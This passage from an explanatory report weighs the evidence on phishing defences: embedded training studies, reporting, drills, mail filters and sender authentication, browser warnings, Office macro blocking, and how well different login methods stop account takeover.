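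Forgetting probably explains only a small part of the weak results at work. People judging a screenshot in a test know to look for phishing, but on a busy morning they may not be looking for it, so someone can pass the test and still click an hour later. Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had just taken the hospital system's annual course did no better than those who had taken it more than a year earlier. Either the course taught very little, or staff remembered it and did not apply it.

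Some staff may also have had little left to learn. Baki and Verma report two studies in which training helped novices and people of intermediate skill but not experts. Employees who take a course every year are presumably closer to expert level than the participants in early experiments were.

### Lessons that only clickers see

Embedded training teaches people only when they click, so everyone it trains has just made a mistake. This makes a company's own records easy to misread. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using data from a large American research university, which sent 17 simulated phishing campaigns to its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. The records cover 192,840 emails to 19,341 people. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the mistake.

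After clicking on one email, people clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% after not clicking. One possible reason is that getting a friendly page and no penalty after a click makes people more careless. Another is that some people are always more likely to click, perhaps because of their job or how they read email, and the lesson makes no difference to them. These explanations call for different responses, because the simulations do harm if the first is right but only identify who is at risk if the second is.

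Comparing each person with their own average removes lasting differences between people, but it can also create a false appearance of improvement. Here, it gives an estimate that a click and its lesson *lower* the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points, which Hydari and colleagues reject as a statistical artefact. Consider someone who clicks on exactly one email out of ten, so that their average is 10%. Unless the click came last, they did not click on the next email, which puts them below their average. They would appear to have improved even if the lesson had no effect.

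The researchers used two other adjustments. One weights each observation to account for past behaviour. Suppose 12% of people in a certain job click on a certain email, but one employee's record of earlier clicks raises her chance to 24%. If she clicks, her observation gets a weight of 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. If she doesn't, it gets 0.88/0.76, or about 1.16. The researchers multiply these weights across each person's successive emails. Predictable clicks count for less and surprising ones for more, so that the clickers and non-clickers being compared have similar histories.

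The other adjustment is for lasting differences in how prone people are to click. It adds proxies for this to the statistical model, such as whether a person clicked on the first email they received, their type of department and their job status.

| Adjustment | Estimated effect of a click and its lesson on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| None | +11.6 points |
| Past behaviour | +9.8 points |
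| Lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Making both adjustments gives a higher figure than making one because standard software cannot combine the weights with the fuller model of individual differences. The combined estimate uses a simpler model, so it probably still includes some lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 as plausible lower and upper limits. The remaining differences favour the lower part of the range, though neither limit is guaranteed, since no list of stand-ins captures everything that makes a person likely to click. On the lower estimate, between 85% and 90% of the apparent tendency to repeat a click comes from lasting differences between people.

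Even a true increase would not prove that the lesson does harm, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the estimate combines the effects of both. In the trial at UC San Diego Health, controls who clicked got an error page instead. Comparing the two groups isolated the effect of the lessons, which helped slightly.

The design of the page also seemed to matter. With a plain page, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. The rise was only 1.3 points if the page explained which emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited, and 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, if it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the clues in the email did slightly worse than pages that did not. These results only suggest what a future trial could test, because the university used one page per campaign and did not assign pages at random.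 The pages about emotion also appeared only after emails that played on curiosity, and people who fall for such an email may be less likely to click on the next one.

People were more likely to repeat a mistake when the next email resembled the last. Clicking on one email raised the estimated chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 points when the two shared no persuasive tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 11.1 points when they used the same ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn from their own errors, since similar emails should then have been the easiest to recognise.

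Many security teams keep a list of "repeat clickers". Hydari and colleagues argue that such a list mainly identifies a stable group of high-risk employees, who may need technical protection or a different way of working more than they need another lesson.

### Advice that costs more than it saves

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that people ignore security advice because it is economically rational to do so, not because they are lazy or ignorant. In his account, the advice would protect them from the direct losses of attacks, but following it takes effort worth far more than those losses.

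This example of the argument uses invented numbers. Suppose that checking links carefully takes an employee one minute a day. Over 220 working days that is 3 hours and 40 minutes, which costs $110 at $30 an hour. Suppose also that, each year, one in a hundred employees who don't check carefully falls for phishing and loses $1,000, an average loss of $10 each. Even if checking prevented every loss, it would cost eleven times what it saved.

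The calculation is different for a company, where one stolen password can lead to a very large loss. If a firm of 1,000 people has a 10% chance each year of a break-in costing $1 million, the expected loss is $100 per employee, and spending a minute a day on checking is almost worth it, provided that checking always works. However, the employee who does the checking does not pay for the break-in, so it can be sensible for her to hurry through her email even when her employer would prefer her not to.

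The 2024 trial by Lain and others fits this account fairly well. The threat gave employees a personal reason to be careful, and they clicked less. The reward, a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, changed neither failures nor reports. Perhaps the reward was too small, but several interviewees said they reported emails because it was part of their job. A rational refusal to check is also hard to distinguish from inattention. The interviewees described clicking through a pile of messages, and few sounded as though they had weighed whether to check.

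Better-written lures make training advice harder to follow. Many lessons tell people to look for clumsy language, and Rozema and Davis expect such clues to disappear as criminals write with AI. The German tutorial started with a message's language, style and sender, but then concentrated on plausible messages, teaching staff to examine the address behind a link and the full name of an attached file. Examining the address can still expose a fluent message, because its link usually has to lead to a site that the attacker controls, but this takes more time and skill than noticing a spelling mistake.

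Some familiar rules for spotting phishing are unreliable no matter who writes the email. The interviewee who could recite the golden rules listed the absence of HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, as a sign of phishing. The German tutorial taught staff that HTTPS is no reason to trust a site.

### Studies in which failures fell

Many organisations that run simulations see failure rates fall, and two large studies report substantial drops. *Spotlight on Phishing* (Quinkert, Degeling and Holz) analysed 429,418 simulated emails that a consulting firm sent to the staff of 77 clients between November 2018 and April 2020. Staff clicked on 19.1% of the emails in the first few weeks of a campaign and on 10.6% in the following months. Sixty-one of the 77 clients improved.

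The study had no control group, and the firm kept no data linking different emails to the same person. The fall could therefore come from learning, easier emails, changes in staff, or people recognising the firm's style. The choice of emails could explain a lot of it, because some combinations of persuasive tactics fooled 3% of recipients and others fooled 34%. A few large clients also influence the pooled result, which is a fall of 8.5 percentage points. When every client counts equally, the fall is 5.3 points, from 15.7% to 10.4%. The firm that supplied the data sells the training, although the researchers were at a university.

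*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European holding company through 2024. Each employee received up to ten simulated phishing emails. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, so the study tested compulsory lessons, unlike the trials in which people could close the page. The failure rate was 8.5% in January and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

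All the employees were in the programme, so again nobody can say what would have happened without it. The baseline is a single month. Different groups received different emails, which fooled between 0% and 36% of recipients. The lowest failure rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday and left their email unread. Tóth and colleagues compared the results with an industry average of 4.1% published by KnowBe4, which sells phishing training and has an interest in showing that its customers do well.

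They also report that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again, and credit the immediate feedback. That figure is no evidence of learning, because when failures are rare, most people who fail once would not fail again anyway. Across the year, 5.1% of the emails led to a failure. If every employee had that same chance of failing each of ten emails and never learned anything, about 59% would never fail, 32% would fail once and 9% would fail more than once. Of those who failed at all, 78% would have failed only once, compared with the reported 70%.

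When a group of new staff joined, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, even though they had all passed an introductory course before getting access to the company's systems. This may mean that months of simulations teach something that a course does not. It may also mean that new employees don't yet know what a normal message from their own HR department looks like.

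In *Avoiding the Hook*, Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 31,940 people to groups that received different training materials or to a comparison group that received none, and used 144 simulated phishing emails. Those given materials clicked significantly less, whether they got videos, texts or quizzes. This is better evidence for training than a falling trend, and the study was larger than any of the trials with disappointing results. But with so many participants, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. Lucy Security, a company that sells phishing simulations and training, paid for part of the work.

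Most people offered a course by Sutter and colleagues never completed one, yet they still did better than people given no materials, which surprised the researchers. The result makes sense if people improve because they are caught and told about it, as the 2024 trial by Lain and others suggests.

Baki and Verma combined ten studies of training in a meta-analysis to estimate one overall effect, and found a large benefit. For email, the effect measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them, was 0.68. This means the average trained person did better than about 75% of untrained people. The odds ratio of 0.905 at UC San Diego Health corresponds, by a standard conversion, to a g of about 0.06, less than a tenth as large.

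Differences in the kind of study probably explain most of the gap. Baki and Verma searched for papers in February 2020, before any of the three large workplace trials had appeared. Their collection mixes experiments that sent people phishing emails during ordinary life with experiments that asked people to sort emails or websites into genuine and fake. People who are sorting emails are already paying attention, so those experiments can measure what training adds to their knowledge. The results also varied widely between studies, and many papers reported too little to be included. Baki and Verma removed Kumaraguru's *School of Phish* as a statistical outlier. The average is good evidence that training can teach people to recognise phishing when they are looking for it, but weak evidence about what they do at work.

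### Whether training raises reporting

Training might be worth keeping more for its effect on reporting than for its effect on clicking, because a few quick reports can protect everyone else. But the measured gains in reporting are also small. At the American university, clicking on an email and receiving the lesson raised the chance that a person would report the next one by about 0.8 percentage points. Staff reported only 5.6% of the emails overall. Rozema and Davis found a gain of one percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance.

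Few people at the same university do the reporting. Someone who had reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everybody else. As with clicking, some of this gap must reflect lasting differences between people. But a security team can count on a small group of regular reporters, and it might gain more by making the report button obvious and answering these people promptly than by trying to persuade the whole workforce.

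At a minimum, training has to tell people that the reporting button exists and how to use it. None of the trials tested how reporting changes without this explanation, because staff in all of them already had instructions. But the explanation takes only a few minutes and does not require teaching anyone to recognise a difficult lure.

### Staff time, trust and announced drills

The main expense of training is employees' working time. The German surveying office has about 2,200 employees, so a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours takes 6,600 to 8,800 hours in total. That is roughly what four or five people work in a year, though only part of the tutorial concerned phishing. A short page shown after a click takes far less time, particularly if most people close it. One interviewee in the 2024 trial called compulsory training a burden on top of the appointments and courses already in the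 calendar, while another wanted more test emails.

Simulations can also damage trust. Sutter and colleagues describe two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many staff were short of money. West Midlands Trains, a British rail company, and Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper publisher, each sent staff simulated phishing emails that promised a one-off payment for their work. Employees who discovered there was no payment were offended, and many demanded a real one. One of the companies apologised publicly. Staff do not expect their employer to treat them as a criminal would, even though the usual argument for testing such a lure is that a criminal might well use it.

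Such cases are not typical. Most of the people interviewed in the 2024 trial approved of the exercises, and some were relieved to have made their mistake in a test. But their company had been running simulations for years, and people who disliked them may have been less willing to volunteer for an interview.

The threat in that trial reduced clicks, and the head of security at the American university also wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. But Sutter and colleagues warn that staff who fear punishment may hide a real mistake. Lain and his co-authors set out to test whether rewards increased reporting, but not whether threats affected it. An employer who copies the threat could end up with fewer clicks but slower warnings, and would miss the delay by tracking only the click rate.

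Lain and his co-authors suggest replacing the surprise tests with drills. The email would be labeled as a test and give the recipient a task, such as reporting it. They compare this with fire drills, which began as surprise tests and became scheduled exercises. Everybody would practice, including the majority who never click, and nobody would have to be deceived or embarrassed. The teaching could move to separate sessions.

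However, an announced drill cannot measure how many people would fall for a real attack, and many security teams run simulations mainly to get that number. The reminder may also work because people are caught out, in which case an announced drill would be less effective. The 2024 paper proposes drills but does not test them. A company could test them fairly easily by giving half its staff announced drills and the other half ordinary simulations for a year, then sending everyone the same unannounced test email.

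### Rules that require training

Many organisations could not stop training even if they were sure it did nothing. Germany's IT Planning Council requires public bodies to run a formal system for managing information security, and one aim of such a system is to improve employees' awareness and knowledge. Reinheimer and colleagues explain that organisations commonly meet this requirement with a training programme. The surveying office's tutorial lasted so long partly because teaching phishing alone would not have satisfied the system's rules. The financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied also had a legal duty to train, which is why its control group was small.

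Rules like these make it harder to find out whether training works, because an organisation that must train everyone cannot easily compare trained staff with untrained staff. Employers still have some choice over the form of the training. The German office chose to remind staff every six months with a video and interactive examples, based on a comparison with two written versions. Other employers under a similar duty could run the same kind of comparison and include a version that takes much less of their employees' time.

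## Filters, warnings and blocked features

An employer that has to keep its training can still reduce how many phishing emails reach staff and how much harm a click does. Most employers already run a mail filter. Browser makers and Microsoft have changed what people see when they open a dangerous page or document, and published some of the results.

### How a mail filter decides

A filter first checks whether an email comes from the domain it claims, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. Rozema and Davis describe three standards for this, all in use at the financial technology firm they studied. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender adds a digital signature to each message. The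 receiving server checks the signature against a key that the domain owner has published, which confirms that the message came from that domain and that nobody altered it on the way. DMARC builds on both by letting the domain owner tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails. Receivers also send the owner reports that help show who is sending mail in its name.

An attacker who poses as a company's IT team can't easily use the company's own address if the company enforces these checks. But the attacker can register a similar-looking domain and set up all three standards for it. Mail from a supplier's hacked account also passes, because it comes from the supplier's real address.

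The filter therefore also examines the message itself. At the financial technology firm, it checked the sender's reputation and the wording, and compared links and attachments with lists of known malicious ones. It could open an attachment on an isolated virtual computer to see what the file did. It also rewrote links so it could check the page again when somebody clicked, because an attacker may put up the fake page only after the email has arrived.

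An email can still be filtered after delivery if an employee reports it and the security team removes the other copies. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that staff had both clicked on and reported. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but removing the other copies within half an hour would probably require automation.

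### Why false alarms are costly

Few of these signals are conclusive, so a filter typically combines them into a score and blocks every message above a threshold. A stricter filter uses a lower threshold.

In this invented example, a company receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 100 are phishing. On a strict setting, its filter blocks 99% of the phishing and 1% of the genuine email. On a lenient setting, it blocks 90% of the phishing and 0.1% of the genuine email.

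| Each day | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails blocked | 99 | 90 |
| Phishing emails delivered | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine emails blocked | 999 | 100 |
| Share of blocked emails that are phishing | 9% | 47% |

The strict filter correctly classifies 99% of phishing emails and 99% of genuine ones, yet ten out of every eleven emails it blocks are genuine. This is because genuine emails outnumber phishing emails by 999 to one, so the 1% of genuine emails that it wrongly blocks is about ten times the total number of phishing emails. If half of the company's email were phishing, 99% of the emails the filter blocked would be phishing.

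Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops nine more phishing emails a day and blocks about 900 more genuine ones. If 10% of recipients fail, those nine emails would have led to roughly one failure. A bank might accept that trade-off, but a hospital whose patients write in by email might not. Quarantining suspicious messages makes mistakes less harmful, but somebody then has to go through more than a thousand messages a day to find the genuine ones. If employees may release their own messages, they again have to judge which ones are safe.

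According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion emails a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. The figure combines phishing with ordinary spam, which is presumably easier to catch, and doesn't cover genuine mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

### The sender rules of 2024

Authentication helps a filter much more when genuine senders use it, because a message without it then looks suspicious. For years, many genuine senders did not use it. Google announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that from February 2024 it would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail, with the threshold set at about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo introduced similar rules without a fixed number. According to Mailgun, an email delivery company, Yahoo advises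 any organisation that regularly sends mass messages to consider itself a bulk sender.

Google enforces its email sender rules without requiring recipients to do anything. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail temporarily limits how much mail it accepts from a bulk sender that fails SPF, and returns an error code identifying the problem.

In October 2024, Neil Kumaran, who manages security products for Gmail, reported the results. Gmail users were getting 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice, according to tech360.tv. He also reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, although the year had almost three months left. Google had earlier reported a 75% fall, but that followed an older, weaker rule requiring all mail to Gmail to have some form of authentication.

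Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* separately suggests that senders responded. The company, which sells authentication services, saw 2.5 million domains newly publish authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

None of these figures measures successful phishing, so the 65% is not an estimate of how much the rules reduce it. A shop that sends a million newsletters and sets up DKIM removes a million messages from the unauthenticated total without stopping any attacks. A criminal who authenticates mail from a look-alike domain also lowers the total. To show whether fewer people became victims, Google would have to publish how many phishing emails reached inboxes, or how many accounts attackers took over, before and after the change. The rules probably do help, because they make it harder to forge a well-known company's exact address,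 and filters can block the domain a criminal has to use instead.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

If a phishing email gets past the filter and somebody clicks, the browser may recognise the page and show a warning. Security specialists long assumed, mostly from laboratory studies, that people ignored such warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this assumption against 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing, most of them in May and June 2013. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had consented to its collection. All the warnings filled the page and let the user continue.

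| Reason for the warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Known malware site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Known phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The phishing and malware warnings were nearly always right, so ideally almost nobody would click through them. They kept people away from the page more than three-quarters of the time. Certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity over an encrypted (SSL) connection, are more often false alarms. An attacker may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has just set something up wrongly, and continuing does no harm.

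In laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of people continued past similar Firefox certificate warnings, compared with 33% here. In one of those studies, 46% said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. So the laboratory studies underestimated how well warnings work, although laboratory studies of training had overestimated its effect at work.

The gap between the two browsers in how often users ignored certificate warnings comes partly from how the warnings were counted. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox by default saved the decision to continue, so it would record two warnings, one of them ignored, or 50%. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so it would record ten warnings, nine of them ignored, or 90%. Chrome also did not let users continue to certain important sites, such as PayPal, where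 they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Some of the people who continued past warnings may have been the most technically confident. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no special protection against a fake login page. But the researchers did not measure anyone's skill directly, and the pattern did not hold for every warning.

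### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues hoped above all that people would understand the new warning. If people didn't understand it, the researchers wanted them at least to choose the safe option, which the researchers called adherence.

The redesigned warning replaced a technical paragraph about certificates with one plain sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. The old warning gave its buttons for leaving and continuing equal prominence. The new one had a bright blue button for leaving and showed the link for continuing only after the user clicked "Advanced".

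In June and July 2014, Chrome assigned some users of its pre-release versions at random to one of four warnings.

| Text | Layout | Warnings shown | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone changed adherence by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the new layout raised adherence by another 26 points. The new text was clearly not enough without the new layout, but the layout might also work only with simple wording, since no group saw the old text in the new layout. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

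The new text hardly improved understanding. Felt and colleagues showed the text of five warnings to people in online surveys and asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. The two possible answers were that their computer might get malware and that a hacker might read their email. Of those who saw the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but people guessing at random would get 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% correctly said that their bank statements were at risk. Most chose "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer.

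The new text therefore improved understanding a little and barely affected behaviour. The new layout changed behaviour a great deal, even though the surveys suggest that most people did not know what the danger was. Workplace training has the opposite problem, because people who know the rules may still click, whereas a prominent button does not depend on what people remember.

Felt and colleagues rightly did not regard this as a full success. Someone who clicks the blue button without understanding the warning will also turn back from a harmless site with an expired certificate, and the researchers could not tell which warnings were false alarms. Some users may not have found the hidden link and may have switched to another browser, although Google saw no complaints about this on its help pages. The habit of clicking the prominent button also gives no protection on a phishing page, because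 the attacker designs the buttons.

### Blocking macros

For years, criminals tricked people into enabling malicious macros in Microsoft Office. When someone opened a document containing macros, Office kept them switched off but showed a notification bar with a prominent button to enable them. Criminals wrote documents that told readers to press the button to see the contents. Microsoft acknowledged that people were unknowingly enabling malicious macros this way, Thurrott reports. Administrators could already remove the choice for files from outside their network, but that setting was off by default, according to Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*.

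In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would start blocking macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to these files, including email attachments, and Office blocks the macros in any document that has the label. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the user now sees a security warning with a "Learn More" button, which leads to an article about the risk and how to enable the macros if necessary. The user can still run the macros, but no longer with a single click.

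*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security vendor Proofpoint, reports that the use of macro attachments in the criminal email campaigns the company tracks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros, the most common type, in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

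The timing of the fall is odd because most users did not have the block yet. According to Office Watch, the rollout ran from mid-2022 to early 2023. Microsoft had already begun disabling an older type of Excel macro, which may explain part of the fall. Criminals may also have switched early because they knew the block was coming. The monthly figures also depend heavily on a few large groups. For example, use of the older macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active.

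The drop was probably not temporary. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that campaigns with macros fell by nearly 66% across all of 2022, and that macros hardly appeared in early 2023. IBM's security researchers, using their own data, found 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022. Criminals choose methods that make money, so the fact that they gave up on macros is good evidence that the block worked against that method.

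However, attackers kept sending malware in other ways. Between October 2021 and June 2022, Proofpoint found that campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, which hold other files as ZIP archives do, rose by nearly 175%. Containers got round the block because Windows labelled the downloaded container as coming from the internet but did not label the document inside, so Office treated that document as local and offered the old button for enabling macros. A shortcut file could start the malware without any macro. Campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%, a figure that mainly reflects how rare they had been. IBM later saw attackers hide malicious files in web pages and in documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program.

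These figures count campaigns and emails, not infected computers, so they can't show how much harm the block prevented. Criminals presumably spend time and money constantly changing their methods, and defenders have to write new detection rules in response. One researcher interviewed for Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* pointed out that many employees had learned in training to beware of macros and now needed lessons about other kinds of file.

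### Getting used to warnings

People tend to stop noticing frequent signals that rarely matter, which psychologists call habituation. The Chrome data offer some evidence of it. Certificates from an issuer that the browser did not trust caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users continued past 81.8% of these. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users continued past 57.4%. Users clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

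Akhawe and Felt believe these times indicate warning fatigue, but there may be another reason. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it and may have good reason to think the site is safe. An expired certificate surprises them because the site worked last week. Some people who clicked quickly may have been making a reasonable judgement they had made many times before.

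Chrome's redesigned warning kept its effect for months, but most users saw a certificate warning no more than once a month. Email warnings could be far more frequent. If the company in the invented example used the strict setting and delivered suspicious messages with a banner, its staff would see 1,098 banners a day, 999 of them on genuine email. They would soon have good reason to ignore the banner. Warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds in the experiment by Lain and colleagues, but no genuine email carried one. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to work out how often a new warning will appear before they introduce it. For email, a less sensitive warning may therefore protect people better over a year, even though it misses more attacks on any given day.

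### Other channels and local settings

A company's mail filter can't examine phone calls or text messages to an employee's own phone. FutureCIO, summarising a Proofpoint report, lists telephone-based attacks among the methods criminals used in 2022, along with conversations that rely entirely on charm. An email that contains only a friendly question or a phone number gives the filter no link or attachment to check. If the conversation later leads to a fake website, the browser may still recognise it, but the browser can't help when a caller persuades someone to read out a password.

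Protection also depends on how each organisation sets up its software. If a domain owner sets DMARC to monitoring only, forged messages still arrive and the owner just gets reports about them. The macro block covers Office on Windows but not on a Mac. It also sometimes blocks genuine files from a company's own network, so administrators have a reason to make exceptions. A Microsoft employee answering questions about the change said that administrators could add the company's cloud storage to a list of trusted sites, and Office would then not block macros in files from there by default. If an attacker got a malicious document into that storage, its macros would be exempt too.

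According to Microsoft's *Trusted Locations for Office files*, employees can exempt a folder from macro blocking by marking it as trusted, unless the organisation's policy prevents it. Someone who regularly gets spreadsheets with macros from a supplier might do this to save time, but Office would then also run the macros in any malicious spreadsheet saved to that folder.

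## Authentication that limits the damage of a stolen password

Some fake login pages get past the mail filter and the browser, and some employees type their passwords into them. What an attacker can do next depends on how employees log in.

### What a phisher can do against each login method

Suppose the office worker has typed her password into the copy of her company's login page. If the company relies on passwords alone, the attacker can log in as her now or in a month, or sell the password to somebody else. If she uses the same password on other sites, the attacker can try it there too.

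Sending a code by text message makes a stolen password harder to use. When someone enters her password on the genuine site, the site texts a short code to her phone, and an attacker who has only the password cannot log in. But a fake login page can ask for the code too. If the attacker starts a real login while she is on the fake page, the code arrives just when she expects one, and she may enter it there. Attackers can also sometimes trick a phone company into giving them control of a victim's number, which lets them receive the codes themselves.

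An authenticator app calculates codes on the phone itself, so controlling the victim's phone number doesn't help an attacker. The attacker also has less time to use a stolen code. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) explains that app codes change every 30 to 60 seconds, whereas texted codes may remain valid for hours or even days. But an attacker who is waiting for an app code can still use it before it changes.

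The user gets a prompt on her phone and taps yes or no to confirm whether she is trying to log in. She has no code to give away, but she may mistake an attacker's login for her own and approve it. Some prompts show the device and location of the login, which gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong.

A security key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. A passkey serves the same purpose using a secret stored on a phone or computer, or in a password manager. Both are forms of phishing-resistant authentication, so a fake login page collects nothing the attacker can use.

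Login codes and prompts show only that a user has her phone with her, so she still has to check that she is on the right site.

### How a login can depend on the site's address

When she registers a security key, it creates two linked numbers for that site. The private number stays on the key and the site stores the public one. Each later login then works like this:

1. The site sends a random number that it will accept only once.
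2. Her browser passes this to the key, together with the address of the site she is on.
3. The key looks for a private number belonging to that address and uses it to sign the message.
4. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the address is its own.

Suppose the genuine site is example.com and the fake one is example-login.com. The attacker can get a random number from the genuine site and pass it on through the fake page. But her browser reports example-login.com, and the key has no private number for that address. Even if she had registered her key with the fake site, the genuine site would reject the signature because the signed data would contain the wrong address.

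A password manager gives part of the same protection. It saves her password with the site's address and offers to fill it in only there. On the fake page it offers nothing, which may make her check the address again. However, she can still copy the password out and paste it in, and the attacker can then use it on the genuine site. Password managers also sometimes fail to fill in a password on a genuine page, for instance after a company moves its login to a new address, so an empty box isn't always a sign of fraud.

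### Hijacking attempts at Google

Doerfler and her colleagues, from New York University and Google, studied real attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. When a login looks suspicious, Google issues a *login challenge*, which asks for extra proof of identity. Many challenges use the same methods as MFA, but they appear only for suspicious logins. The researchers measured the share of challenges that attackers failed.

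| Challenge | Automated attacks | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place of the last login | 100% | 10% ± 2 | – |
| Give the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Give the second email address on the account | 73% | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
| Code sent to a second email address | 100% | 92% ± 3 | – |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% ± 7 | – |
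| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% | 100% ± 28 | – |

The dashes mark samples of fewer than ten. The automated attacks came from programs trying leaked or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts. These programs have no way to get a code from the victim, so almost any second step stops them. Doerfler and colleagues add that some programs may only have been checking whether a password worked, without trying to pass the challenge.

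The phishing column starts from 400,000 accounts whose correct passwords phishers had stolen. About four-fifths had no new logins during the study. Among the rest, the researchers identified 50,867 challenges that phishers had faced. Google shows a challenge only after someone enters the correct password, so these phishers would presumably have got in if there had been no challenge. The researchers could therefore measure what a challenge prevents without a separate control group.

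The comparison between methods is less reliable. Google always chose the strongest challenge an account could support, so people who were asked about their last login had usually not registered a phone, and they may have differed from other users in many other ways. Still, such differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 10% and 99%. The low figure is low because a fake page can ask victims for their phone number or record roughly where they are.

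Phone prompts did better than texted codes against phishing, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because people noticed the wrong location or device on the prompt. App codes seem to have done slightly worse than texted ones, but with a seven-point margin of error, the true order could be the reverse.

The result for security keys needs more caution than it usually gets. Its 28-point margin of error implies about a dozen attempts. If phishers could beat a key one time in ten, twelve attempts in a row would still fail more than a quarter of the time. Two targeted attacks on accounts with keys also failed, but that adds little evidence. Doerfler and colleagues call keys the only 100% guarantee against remote password theft, but that claim rests on how keys work, because about fourteen attempts are too few to support it.

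The attackers in 2018 also gave up easily. When phishers met a phone prompt, they skipped it 45% of the time to look for an alternative, and the study counts each skip as a prevented attack. Attackers with better tools for capturing codes and approvals would have less reason to give up.

Attackers who targeted particular people were more persistent. They skipped only 12% of the texted codes and passed 24%. The 24% is per challenge, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 56% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a victim who refuses once may be more careful the next time, but the rate per challenge still understates the danger to a person under repeated attack.

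### Accounts with and without MFA at Microsoft

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compares business accounts at Microsoft with and without MFA, using data from April to September 2022.

Microsoft doesn't know how many accounts attackers broke into, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Its specialists reviewed a selection of accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed some break-ins. The researchers then estimated the total with the *benchmark-multiplier method*, which epidemiologists use for things people underreport, such as drug use. If reviewers confirm 100 break-ins, and a random sample suggests the reviews catch 2% of all break-ins, the estimated total is 100/0.02, or 5,000.

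| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Multiplier, approximately | 39 | 466 |
| Estimated break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

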